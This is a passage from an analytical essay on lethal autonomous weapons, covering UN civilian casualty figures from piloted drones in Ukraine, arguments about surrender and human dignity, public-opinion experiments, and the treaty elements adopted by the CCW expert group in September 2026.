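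### Piloted drones in Ukraine

There is far more evidence on drones that people control. A pilot uses a live camera to decide whom to strike and when, the explosive charge is small, and the battery lasts about an hour. By every measure in the control criterion, these drones are among the most closely controlled weapons in any army. If human control prevents unacceptable harm, they should cause little of it.

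The UN monitoring mission has counted the civilians killed and injured by short-range drones in Ukraine. *Deadly Drones* covers the war up to April 2025. Later figures come from UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) for May 2026, UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) for June, Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) for July and Actualno's *Кървав октомври 2026 г* (2026) for October.

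| Period | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to April 2025 | 395 | 2,635 |
| May 2026 | 64 | 539 |
| June 2026 | 89 | 588 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

From May to July 2026, short-range drones killed 264 civilians, two-thirds as many as in the first 38 months of the war. Long-range missiles and drones are still the main danger to civilians in Ukraine as a whole. In October they accounted for more than half of civilian casualties, and short-range drones for 19 per cent, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026). The arrival of a more precise weapon did not reduce total civilian casualties, which were 63 per cent higher in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier.

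The pilots were hitting what they aimed at. *Deadly Drones* describes them dropping explosives through the windscreens of moving cars and the roof vents of buses. The mission recorded at least 237 attacks that killed or injured people in civilian cars and buses, and at least 29 on ambulances and other first responders. It also reviewed more than 100 videos from Russian drones in the Kherson region, in which some pilots appeared to attack the first moving vehicle they saw. In one attack, a 68-year-old man got out of his car, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands, and the pilot dropped a shell on him.

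Men made up about two-thirds of the casualties from drones, against 50 to 55 per cent from other weapons in the Kherson region. The mission suggests that pilots may have assumed men were soldiers without checking. If so, pilots who could see their targets clearly on screen still attacked people because they matched a crude profile, which is what critics fear autonomous weapons will do.

UN investigators concluded that much of this was deliberate. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) interviewed 226 people, examined more than 500 videos and established the location of 247. It found that Russian units under a central command had attacked civilians along more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro river, and that these attacks amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer. In its view, the live cameras left no doubt about what the perpetrators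 knew and intended. An earlier paper by the commission, *They are hunting us*, found that the main purpose of the attacks in Kherson was to spread terror. Russia did not answer the commission's 35 requests for access, information and meetings. The commission also investigated alleged Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians in occupied areas, but could not reach a conclusion without access. The monitoring mission attributes 89 per cent of drone casualties up to April 2025 to Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory.

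Human control, then, does not prevent unacceptable harm when the people in control intend it or do not care, so a human decision is not a safeguard in itself. This supports Arkin less than it might seem to, because his argument is strongest against crimes of panic and rage, and the commission describes a policy. A machine that feels no anger would carry out the same policy. Telegram channels that publish footage of the attacks have announced that in some areas "any movement of motor vehicles will be considered a legitimate target". The mission could not establish who ran the channels, but an engineer could easily turn that sentence into a target profile.

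The figures also omit attacks that pilots broke off, for instance after seeing a child, so they cannot show how many more people would have died if software had chosen the targets. Pilots can refuse orders, and they leave evidence that can help identify those responsible. The commission identified drone units, operators and commanders partly from videos posted by the attackers or people close to them, but a drone with no radio link transmits no footage.

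In response, the UN mission asked armies to train pilots in the law, verify targets, review their strikes and prosecute offenders. It treated piloted drones as lawful weapons that people were using unlawfully, and did not ask states to ban them. The same response would fit an autonomous weapon that killed civilians because an army sent it to kill them. Banning autonomous weapons under the harm criterion would require evidence that they kill too many civilians even when an army is trying to obey the law. Neither the strike in Zaporizhzhia nor anything published about Ukraine's tests provides that evidence.

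### Acting before the harm can be counted

Campaigners have never wanted to wait for that evidence. In 2016 Human Rights Watch called for a ban before the weapons reached arsenals. Ten years later Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to open negotiations before the weapons became "entrenched in military practice". A government that acts that early, however, cannot know how much harm it is preventing.

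The precautionary argument is that governments should not wait for proof before acting if a harm may be grave and hard to reverse. But a ban might also lead to deaths. If Arkin is right, it would leave civilians facing shells and frightened soldiers for longer than necessary. Two critics quoted by Human Rights Watch warn against giving up "reduced battlefield harm" merely to uphold a principle that a human must always be accountable. Governments cannot decide which of these risks to avoid on the basis of precaution alone.

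The case for restriction is somewhat stronger because a mistaken ban would be easier to correct than a mistaken decision to allow the weapons. States could relax a ban if trials showed that autonomous weapons protected civilians, and the recent withdrawals from the mine treaty show how quickly states can change course. Recalling millions of cheap drones would be much harder. The Russian army gets Nvidia's minicomputer, probably through resellers, even though Nvidia does not sell it in Russia. This also counts against a ban, because a rule about parts that students can buy will be hard to enforce.

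Precaution also supports requiring armies to prove that their autonomous weapons would not harm civilians unacceptably. Armies hold the test data, and there is reason to distrust results from test ranges, since Israeli bomblets failed far more often in Lebanon than their supporters had claimed. A government that wanted to send autonomous drones over inhabited land could be asked to show how often they strike the wrong thing in conditions like those of the war where it would use them.

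The strength of the precautionary argument depends on the weapon. States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them, but they already knew what a laser does to an eye. The harm from an autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on its error rate and where it is used. The argument is persuasive against drones that search towns for anything resembling a vehicle or a person, because the possible harm is great and nobody outside the armies knows the error rate. It is weak against ships' autonomous guns, which navies have used for decades.

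Waiting might not produce a count in any case. The UN mission classifies casualties by type of weapon, so it counts a cyclist killed by a short-range drone the same way whether a pilot or a program selected him. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could determine more because some of the drones failed to explode and their computers were not encrypted. An army that fixed both faults could kill civilians with autonomous weapons for years without any statistics showing that the weapons were autonomous.

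## Whether autonomous weapons harm combatants unacceptably

A bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or an autonomous gun fires it. The rule on unnecessary suffering concerns the injuries a weapon causes, so making a weapon autonomous does not by itself violate the rule. The ICRC applies the rule to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. A laser designed to blind people permanently, for example, would be unlawful whether or not it was autonomous. Autonomy alone would not put a weapon over the SIrUS project's medical thresholds either, because they also compare injuries.

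Critics who think that using autonomous weapons wrongs combatants therefore need other grounds. They argue that the weapons will kill soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, that death by algorithm violates human dignity, and that the public conscience rejects it.

### Soldiers who surrender or are wounded

The law protects a soldier who is hors de combat from attack, much as it protects civilians. If a weapon kills him, the wrong is that it hit him, regardless of the kind of wound. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) notes that the duty to verify targets extends to this protection. A commander cannot check an unknown soldier's status in advance, so the weapon's sensors and software would have to do it.

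The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could recognise when soldiers are surrendering, partly because states have never agreed on a single way to do it. France and Belgium are among those that treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. Wounded soldiers are no easier to recognise. One may lie still, another may wave his arms in pain, and a third may crawl towards the enemy's lines for medical help, which a sensor could register as an advance.

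The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands. To a sensor, he might look like a soldier about to shoulder a rifle and fire. An army could try several target profiles, but each has a flaw:

- If the weapon strikes anyone in enemy uniform, it will kill him even after the rifle is on the ground, because surrendering does not change his clothes.
- If it strikes anyone holding a rifle, it will kill him if it detects him a second before he lets go.
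- If it spares anyone with empty hands, he survives, but enemy soldiers will learn to drop their rifles when they hear a drone and pick them up once it has gone. That is not surrender, and an army losing targets this way would be tempted to return to a stricter profile.

A human soldier, like a drone, may misread the movements of a fighter who is trying to surrender, but the soldier can take cover, shout an order and see whether the fighter steps away from his rifle. Engineers might build a drone that also waits for a response, but nobody would be there to take the fighter prisoner. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* distinguishes between attempting to surrender, processing the surrender and completing it. A drone operating alone could at best respond to the attempt.

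Heller (2023) is more optimistic about machines in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen, points out that soldiers in uniform are lawful targets whatever they intend, so a weapon need only recognise the uniform. He cites Chinese software that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also argues that critics misunderstand what distinction requires. This is a fair answer to the worry that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, at least in wars between uniformed armies, but it does not address the danger to a soldier who is laying down his rifle. He is still in uniform, so a weapon that recognised uniforms better would be more likely to hit him.

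Older weapons, such as artillery shells, can't recognise surrender either. The philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts this, and in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) he argues that an army may ethically use an autonomous weapon that can't recognise surrender if its targets have little opportunity to surrender between launch and impact. He expects weapons that operate for long periods to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably. He holds that an army owes surrendering soldiers at least as much when it sends a robot as when it sends a person.

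On this view, a time limit addresses much of the problem, as it does for the control criterion, because hardly anyone will surrender during a ten-second flight but many might during a six-hour search. But a time limit does not protect soldiers already wounded at launch. A shell may also kill wounded men near its target, but the gunner was not aiming at them, whereas an autonomous weapon could select a wounded man as its target.

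The ICRC thinks that weapons which target people but can't recognise surrender or helplessness may also violate the rule against denying quarter, depending on how an army uses them. This rule forbids armies to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC is most concerned about swarms and other large-scale uses, because some of the weapons would strike soldiers whom others had already put out of action. A swarm programmed to strike anything warm would keep finding the wounded until none were left alive, whereas an artillery barrage, which may lawfully wipe out a platoon, doesn't search for the people it missed.

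The Ukrainian drone maker's remark that everything would be dead after a launch comes close to what the rule against denying quarter forbids, although he was describing the expected result, not an order to leave no survivors. One mistaken strike on a surrendering soldier would not amount to denying quarter, so the rule is better suited to condemning particular uses of a weapon than a whole type of weapon.

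Of the three grounds, this one fits the harm criterion best, because states already agree that killing a soldier who has surrendered is unacceptable. But it holds only while machines are worse than soldiers at sparing people who surrender. Soldiers also shoot people trying to surrender, and machines might learn to recognize surrender. There is also little evidence for this ground. The best-known accounts of autonomous strikes, from Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia, don't mention anyone surrendering. The UN panel on Libya wrote of retreating forces, but retreating soldiers are still lawful targets.

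### The dignity argument

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), would object to autonomous weapons even if engineers could make them spare every soldier who surrendered. They worry that a campaign built on protecting civilians implies that it is acceptable for machines to kill soldiers, who have human dignity too. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, raised the objection from dignity in 2013, and the philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that humans must make life-and-death decisions. In 2020, Human Rights Watch based one of its two proposed prohibitions on dignity.

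Their arguments differ in detail, but they share roughly this structure:

1. Every person has a dignity that others violate by treating them as a mere object, and enemy soldiers keep theirs in war.
2. Killing someone without treating them as an object requires a human being who understands what it means to take a life and decides to use force against them.
3. When an autonomous weapon targets people, software matches sensor data to a profile, and no human makes that decision.
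4. An army that uses such a weapon therefore treats the people it kills as objects.
5. Treating people as objects is wrong, whatever good comes of it.
6. Therefore, armies should not use autonomous weapons to target people.

For the first premise, Rosert and Sauer cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Germany's constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable. The strongest statement of the second premise comes from Heyns. In a passage that Heller quotes, Heyns wrote that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of using force, so a human should "decide afresh" each time. Rosert and Sauer add that the victim of an autonomous weapon becomes a data point for a machine that doesn't understand what it means to kill.

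Heller disputes the third premise, arguing that autonomous weapons don't decide anything but only carry out targeting rules that people gave them. In his view, whoever determined which kinds of people the weapon would attack has decided to kill. Sparrow, a leading critic of autonomous weapons, concedes part of this. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he argued that they fail to respect the enemy's humanity, but he allowed that a robot might be a tool with which an officer tries to kill someone not yet identified. A defender of the premise can answer that choosing a category of people in advance is not the fresh decision about each use of force that Heyns demanded.

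That answer exposes the argument to Heller's main objection, that many accepted weapons and tactics would fail the same test. The crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet never see the people they kill. Gunners firing a barrage shell an area without aiming at anyone in particular. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. American drone crews have carried out "signature strikes" on groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism, without knowing who they were.

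Supporters of the dignity argument can accept the comparison and condemn those practices too. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, place autonomous weapons in a long history of systematic killing and argue that dehumanisation is real and affects the people who use such weapons as well as their targets. Alternatively, supporters can say that a gunner chooses a place and hits whoever is there, whereas an autonomous weapon is triggered by the heat or shape of a person's body. This separates autonomous weapons from artillery, but much less clearly from signature strikes.

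The objection weakens the argument from past bans more than it weakens the moral argument, because someone who argues on moral grounds can condemn both barrages and autonomous weapons. Someone who appeals to consistency with past bans has to explain why states should prohibit in one weapon what they have long tolerated in others.

**Soldiers killed by autonomous weapons are no worse off than soldiers killed by humans.** They die either way, and Heller adds that someone killed from a distance cannot know whether a human or a machine selected the target. Some people might even prefer to be killed by a machine. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests that being killed by a human adds the anguish of knowing that the killer could have shown mercy and did not. Heller also discusses evidence from Yemen that people fear death from drones more than death from soldiers, but humans pilot those drones,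 so this is weak evidence about autonomous weapons.

Rosert and Sauer reply that the manner of killing matters to the person who dies, and even more to the society that does the killing. If no soldier carries the moral burden of taking a life, they argue, a society may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms. Heller doubts that soldiers in a firefight think about the value of life, and the person who programs or activates an autonomous weapon can feel burdened too. Nobody has measured the predicted effect on society. The claim about the victim doesn't depend on a measurable effect, because the laws of war already recognise that people can wrong someone without leaving them worse off. They forbid mutilating the dead, who cannot suffer.

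**Dignity is vague.** Rosert and Sauer accept that dignity has no agreed definition but point out that the same is true of proportionality and unnecessary suffering, on which the law of war depends. Vagueness therefore doesn't defeat the dignity argument by itself, but it can be a serious problem when both sides can invoke the same idea. Heller compares a quick death from an accurate machine with being burned alive by a soldier's flamethrower. Someone could plausibly call the first death more dignified, and defenders of the dignity argument need a reason to disagree.

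The fifth premise is the hardest to defend. Suppose that using autonomous weapons in a war would cut civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000. Heller quotes three philosophers who criticise autonomous weapons because machines cannot act for the right reasons, but who concede that a reduction this large might override their objection. Holding to the premise would mean accepting the extra 9,000 deaths. The premise could be weakened so that an indignity is wrong unless it prevents something much worse, but the conclusion would then depend on casualty figures that nobody has. Heller thinks no argument can settle the matter for people who accept the premise in its absolute form.

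Rosert and Sauer also had tactical reasons for putting dignity first. Better technology could undermine the claim that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate, but not an objection to machines killing people at all. They also expected dignity to appeal to a public whose reaction to these weapons is "mostly visceral". These are reasons to campaign on dignity, but they don't make the argument's premises more likely to be true. Surveys can test whether the public does react this way.

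### Surveys and the public conscience

Public attitudes could have legal weight because the Martens Clause refers to the dictates of public conscience. Simple polls strengthen the campaigners' case. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that 61 per cent of 18,795 people opposed using autonomous weapons in war and 22 per cent supported it. Support reached 50 per cent in India, and Israelis were evenly split. In an earlier survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, about 55 per cent of Americans were opposed, as were most military personnel.

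Researchers disagree about whether such polls measure a public conscience. When Michael Horowitz repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added scenarios in which autonomous weapons were more useful than the alternatives, opposition weakened. Carpenter (2016) criticised his approach in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, and Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* that simple polls mix people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons in general. The disagreement is partly about what a conscience is. A simple poll may capture it if it is people's first moral reaction, but an experiment that tells people the consequences is better if it is a judgement they reach after weighing them.

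The most informative experiment is in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023). In June 2022, the researchers asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander was about to strike a suspected training camp in a village, and respondents chose between a drone with a remote pilot and an autonomous one. The researchers randomly varied the stated risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents.

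The table shows changes in the odds of choosing the autonomous drone (the share who chose it divided by the share who did not). The researchers reported the 7 per cent figure. The other percentages are approximate, calculated from that figure using the reported odds ratios.

| What respondents learned about the risk to civilians | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
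| Nothing | Starting point | 7% |
| The same for both drones | 2.0 times the odds with no information | About 13% |
| Slightly higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 times the odds at equal risk | About 60% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times the odds in the row above, not a significant change | About 65% |

A fifth group learned that the risks were equal and that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths. This made no significant difference. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, more than half thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred.

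Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons is explained by the belief that they will make more errors. Another 300 Americans, given no figures, estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. When the researchers led people to believe that the autonomous drone was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target, a majority preferred it.

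Errors don't explain all of the opposition. When the risks were equal, almost nine in ten respondents still wanted a human pilot. This may reflect an objection to losing human control, though the question forced people to choose, so even a faint preference for a pilot would have produced the same answer. Firm objectors are easier to identify in the group told that the autonomous drone was much safer for civilians, about a third of whom still rejected it. Some of them may have disbelieved the figures, so this experiment is probably evidence of principled objection in at most a third of respondents.

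Few of these objections seem to be about dignity as campaigners describe it. Rosendorf and colleagues questioned 836 of the original respondents again a month later, asking, for instance, whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". People with stronger concerns of this kind were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many set them aside when it was safer. In the survey of 1,037 people, 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to do so, yet 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity. Those who objected on principle apparently thought a human should make the decision, but not that the victim suffered a special indignity.

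People give somewhat different reasons when researchers ask them directly. In a 2020 Ipsos survey that Rosendorf and colleagues cite, about 66 per cent of opponents said that letting machines make lethal decisions would cross a moral line. In another survey they cite, 42 per cent of opponents worried about technical failures. People may sincerely hold a moral objection and still give it up when they learn that acting on it would lead to civilian deaths. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) similarly found in two American surveys that moral conviction was common, but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

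Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a newer experiment by the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann, which covered Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, though support was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. That answers one doubt about the 2022 experiment, that people might have accepted the autonomous drone only because its targets were terrorists.

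*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, and in every country they gave the least support to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. But average support for it fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. This is far milder than the opposition Ipsos found, perhaps because the question described a defensive system. People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle supported the system less, but belief in the general benefits of AI predicted people's answers about four times as strongly as that rejection did.

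We can learn little from this about harm to combatants. The risk in the 2022 experiment was to civilians, and respondents did not have to consider an insurgent who was wounded or trying to surrender. The question about enemy units is more relevant, but respondents may have pictured tanks rather than soldiers. Research on dehumanisation is at an even earlier stage. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, notes that nobody had tested whether new weapons dehumanise their targets and so make the public more willing to support force. He describes an experiment in the United States and Israel that varies how words and pictures present the target and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision.

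The public can object to a type of weapon regardless of how many people it kills. In an experiment described in Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, respondents preferred conventional strikes to cluster munitions, and cluster munitions to chemical weapons, even when casualties and effectiveness were the same. The preference for a human pilot when the risks are equal may be a similar reaction. But it only weakly supports a ban under the Martens Clause, because most people gave it up for a slightly lower risk to civilians.

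### Whether dignity is a form of harm

Campaigners could bring indignity under the harm criterion by calling it a harm. But the evidence of harm behind past bans consisted largely of wounds, deaths and disabilities, and a weapon's defenders could answer it by showing that fewer people got hurt. Such a finding could not answer the dignity argument, under which the killing is wrong even when the wounds and the number of dead are the same. If indignity counted as harm, every autonomous weapon that targets people would be unacceptably harmful, however few soldiers it wrongly killed.

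Dignity is closer to the control criterion, but an attack can satisfy one and violate the other. In a signature strike, a pilot controls the weapon but still picks out men because they fit a pattern. When a sensor-fused munition selects a tank, no human has chosen the target, but the profile describes a vehicle rather than a human body. Rosert and Sauer would have to object to the munition, because they want humans to make every life-and-death decision on the battlefield. Human Rights Watch's dignity-based prohibition would probably allow it, since that prohibition concerns weapons that pick out people.

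Treating dignity as a third criterion is therefore clearer. Past bans give this criterion little support. An anti-personnel mine detects its victim only as a weight, but states said they banned it because of the casualties it caused. The ban on blinding lasers is a closer precedent, but it dealt with a lifelong disability that doctors could describe in advance. A government could consistently accept both bans for the reasons states gave at the time and still reject the dignity argument.

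## How proposed treaty rules use the two criteria

Most proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons have two tiers, banning some of these weapons outright and restricting how armies may use the rest. A government could then accept a ship's defensive gun but reject a drone that hunts people, which a ban on the whole class would not allow. The two-tier design has support on both sides of the debate. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland told the CCW expert group in September that it wanted "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others", and the American delegate replied that the draft seemed to do this well. The two sides disagree about which weapons to ban, and whether to ban any that existing law does not already forbid.

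### Bans on weapons and duties on users

Treaty drafters can turn the control criterion into either a ban or a duty. A ban forbids armies to use, and perhaps to own, a certain kind of weapon, such as one whose effects its user cannot predict. A duty requires anyone who uses an autonomous weapon to keep a certain degree of control over it. Someone using a munition with a well-tested heat sensor might meet the duty during ten minutes over an empty road but violate it during six hours over a city, whereas a ban on the munition would apply in both places.

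Rosert and Sauer point out that autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any weapon. This is a bigger problem for a ban on a category of weapons than for a duty to control the use of force. To ban a category, states have to define its boundary, and a software update could then move a drone across that boundary overnight. A duty doesn't require such a boundary, and it would also cover weapons that nobody has invented yet.

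A duty to control a weapon is hard to enforce. A ban on mines is easier, because an inspector can count the mines in a warehouse and a soldier can know that a mine is illegal without studying the battlefield. To judge whether a commander controlled a drone, an investigator would need to know what the commander knew about the area, what the drone's tests had shown and what limits the crew had set. The army could also build and stockpile as many drones as it liked, then drop the limits once it started losing a war.

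The harm criterion is hard to write into a treaty for a different reason. A rule against weapons that kill too many civilians could only be applied after the deaths. Drafters therefore look for a feature that tends to accompany the harm and that they can check in advance, such as whether the weapon targets people. The mine ban takes the same approach by defining the banned mines by what sets them off.

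### The ICRC and campaign proposals

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects and those that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes wording for the second ban. This would bar states from ever developing or using an autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or one whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase comes almost word for word from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

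The ICRC justifies this ban mainly by the harm it expects the weapons to do to civilians and to soldiers who are hors de combat. It adds that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire them. But the ban would also cover a weapon that turned out to be very accurate.

For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. Its August paper proposes that armies use them only against "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. A civilian bus would be off limits even while it carried troops, and so would a petrol station. The Russian drone sent to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have broken this rule, and nobody would have needed to find out whether the station was supplying the army.

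The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would ban those that humans cannot meaningfully control as well, and restrict the rest, according to Anews. This second ban could be broader than the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons. Suppose a drone reliably attacks every armoured vehicle in a valley but gives nobody a chance to stop it. Its user can foresee the effects, so the ICRC's ban might not cover it. The campaign's ban would cover it under some accounts of "meaningful" control but not under others.

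### What the expert group adopted in September 2026

The expert group adopted its "set of elements of an instrument" by consensus on the night of 4 September. The elements are provisions that a later agreement might contain, and the group did not decide whether that agreement would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements the following week at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements define autonomous weapons, affirm that humanitarian law applies to them, set out related prohibitions, and require "control and human judgment" so that the weapons' use complies with the law. They also include measures to reduce risks and hold people responsible.

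The control criterion is therefore present, but in a weaker form than campaigners wanted. Three days before the adoption, Bonnie Docherty had asked for "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control", in a statement published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The chair, Türkiye and the United States all later used a phrase in which "human" comes only before "judgment". A government could use this wording to argue that a timer or a boundary in the weapon's software supplies the control. Italy said that people exercise the control "directly or indirectly", while France read the report as reaffirming that humans exercise control over these weapons.

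Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law, according to the United Nations transcript for 4 September. The delegate also said that they do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

The proposed prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The first prohibition in the December 2025 draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS forbade the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are "inherently indiscriminate" or cannot otherwise comply with humanitarian law, which are rules that already apply to every weapon. Another forbade using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This is the most defensible form of the control criterion because it depends on what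 the user can foresee.

That second prohibition was paragraph 32 of the July 2026 draft, according to the ICRC. On the last day, Türkiye said it accepted paragraph 32 and other provisions containing the word "must" only as descriptions of obligations states already had. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the adopted prohibitions as restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

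Hardly any government would object to a rule of that kind. In 2025 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon, autonomous or not, "that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law". But each army decides for itself, usually in private, which of its weapons the rule covers.

On 3 September, in the final week, the chair deleted a paragraph that Austria described as dealing with manufacturing and other issues. Under the December draft, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from the few they needed for training and countermeasures. This part most resembled the treaties on mines and chemical weapons, which also forbid possession. The chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked "watering down existing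 obligations". Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion.

According to Human Rights Watch, states had also cut design and development, ethical considerations, and the requirements on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability by the time the group adopted the report. States also narrowed the relevant law from international law in general to humanitarian law, which leaves out the human rights law that governs policing. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the governments that insisted on changes. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

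Dropping predictability weakens the control criterion most, because foreseeing what a weapon will do is the form of control that the older treaties best support. The chair had noted on 3 September that some delegations did not see the dropped terms as agreed legal terms. Part of the idea survives because, by his account, the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. But an army could understand that a swarm behaves erratically and still deploy it.

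France later listed several missing points that needed more work, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. The December draft had included such a limit, which expressly covered "real-time machine learning". It would have applied to weapons that keep changing how they select targets after activation, which are the weapons most clearly outside human control.

The harm criterion appears only through existing rules, such as those on unnecessary suffering and the protection of civilians. The July draft already lacked a ban on weapons that target people, and states had removed an earlier restriction on targets. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch nevertheless urged governments to adopt the draft. Docherty said that a ban on targeting people "can wait for negotiations". This was a reasonable compromise if negotiations followed, but the text lacked the rule campaigners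 cared most about when states met in November to decide whether to negotiate.

The elements have no legal force and add little to what the law already requires. Their main value is that states which disagree about a treaty accepted a common description of autonomous weapons and agreed that control and human judgement are necessary for using them lawfully. The United States said the paragraphs on that subject reflected "critical advances in our collective thinking". Campaigners can cite the agreement against a government that later claims human control is irrelevant, but they can't use it to show how much control the law requires.

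### Two weapons under the three proposals

The differences are easier to see with two weapons: a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, and a drone that searches an area for human shapes and attacks them.

| | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots | September 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of control | Can the user predict the effects? | Do people have meaningful control? | Is there enough control and human judgement to comply with humanitarian law? |
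| Weapons that target people | Banned | Banned | Not banned as a class |
| Ship's gun | Allowed, with limits on where and how long it operates | Probably allowed, if the crew has meaningful control | Allowed, if the crew uses it lawfully |
| Drone hunting people | Banned | Banned | Depends on the drone and how the army uses it |

All three proposals could allow the ship's gun. Under the ICRC's rules, a missile is a military objective by nature, and the crew can switch the gun off when the ship enters a busy port. The campaign's approach would depend more on what the crew knows and whether it can intervene. The September elements probably count the gun as a lethal autonomous weapon even though its purpose is to destroy missiles, because the chair's interpretation depends on what a weapon can do. That classification does not ban the gun, and Türkiye specified that autonomous functions for "self-protection"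 remain acceptable within limits that a person has authorised.

The proposals treat the drone differently. Under the ICRC's and the campaign's rules, a lawyer needs to know only that it targets people to conclude that it is banned. Under the September elements, the army could defend using it in several ways. It could say that its officers had identified a particular enemy platoon, in which case, on the chair's interpretation, the drone need not count as an autonomous weapon for that attack. If the drone does count, the army could say that only enemy soldiers were in the area, that it had tested the software, and that a commander had limited the flight to 20 minutes. An outsider would have to check all these claims, and whether any of the soldiers were surrendering or wounded, before concluding that the attack was unlawful.

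An army could exploit the ICRC's proposals too, most obviously by programming the drone to look for motorcycles instead of riders. The ban on targeting people might not cover that drone, but the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature would, because a motorcycle is not military by nature. Both rules are therefore needed, which is why the ICRC regarded the absence of both from the July draft as a serious weakness.

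### Where states stand

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons with the support of 163 states. That is close to the 164 that backed the previous year's resolution in the full Assembly, where the committee's resolutions go next. According to Anews, the ICRC described the new resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, which could be a political declaration or a treaty.

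Fewer governments have explicitly asked for binding rules, although the number is growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Human Rights Watch put the figure at 76 after the September session, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that expressed support for a treaty during the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November.

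Any one member of the CCW can block a proposal, even if a majority supports it. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states begin negotiations, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

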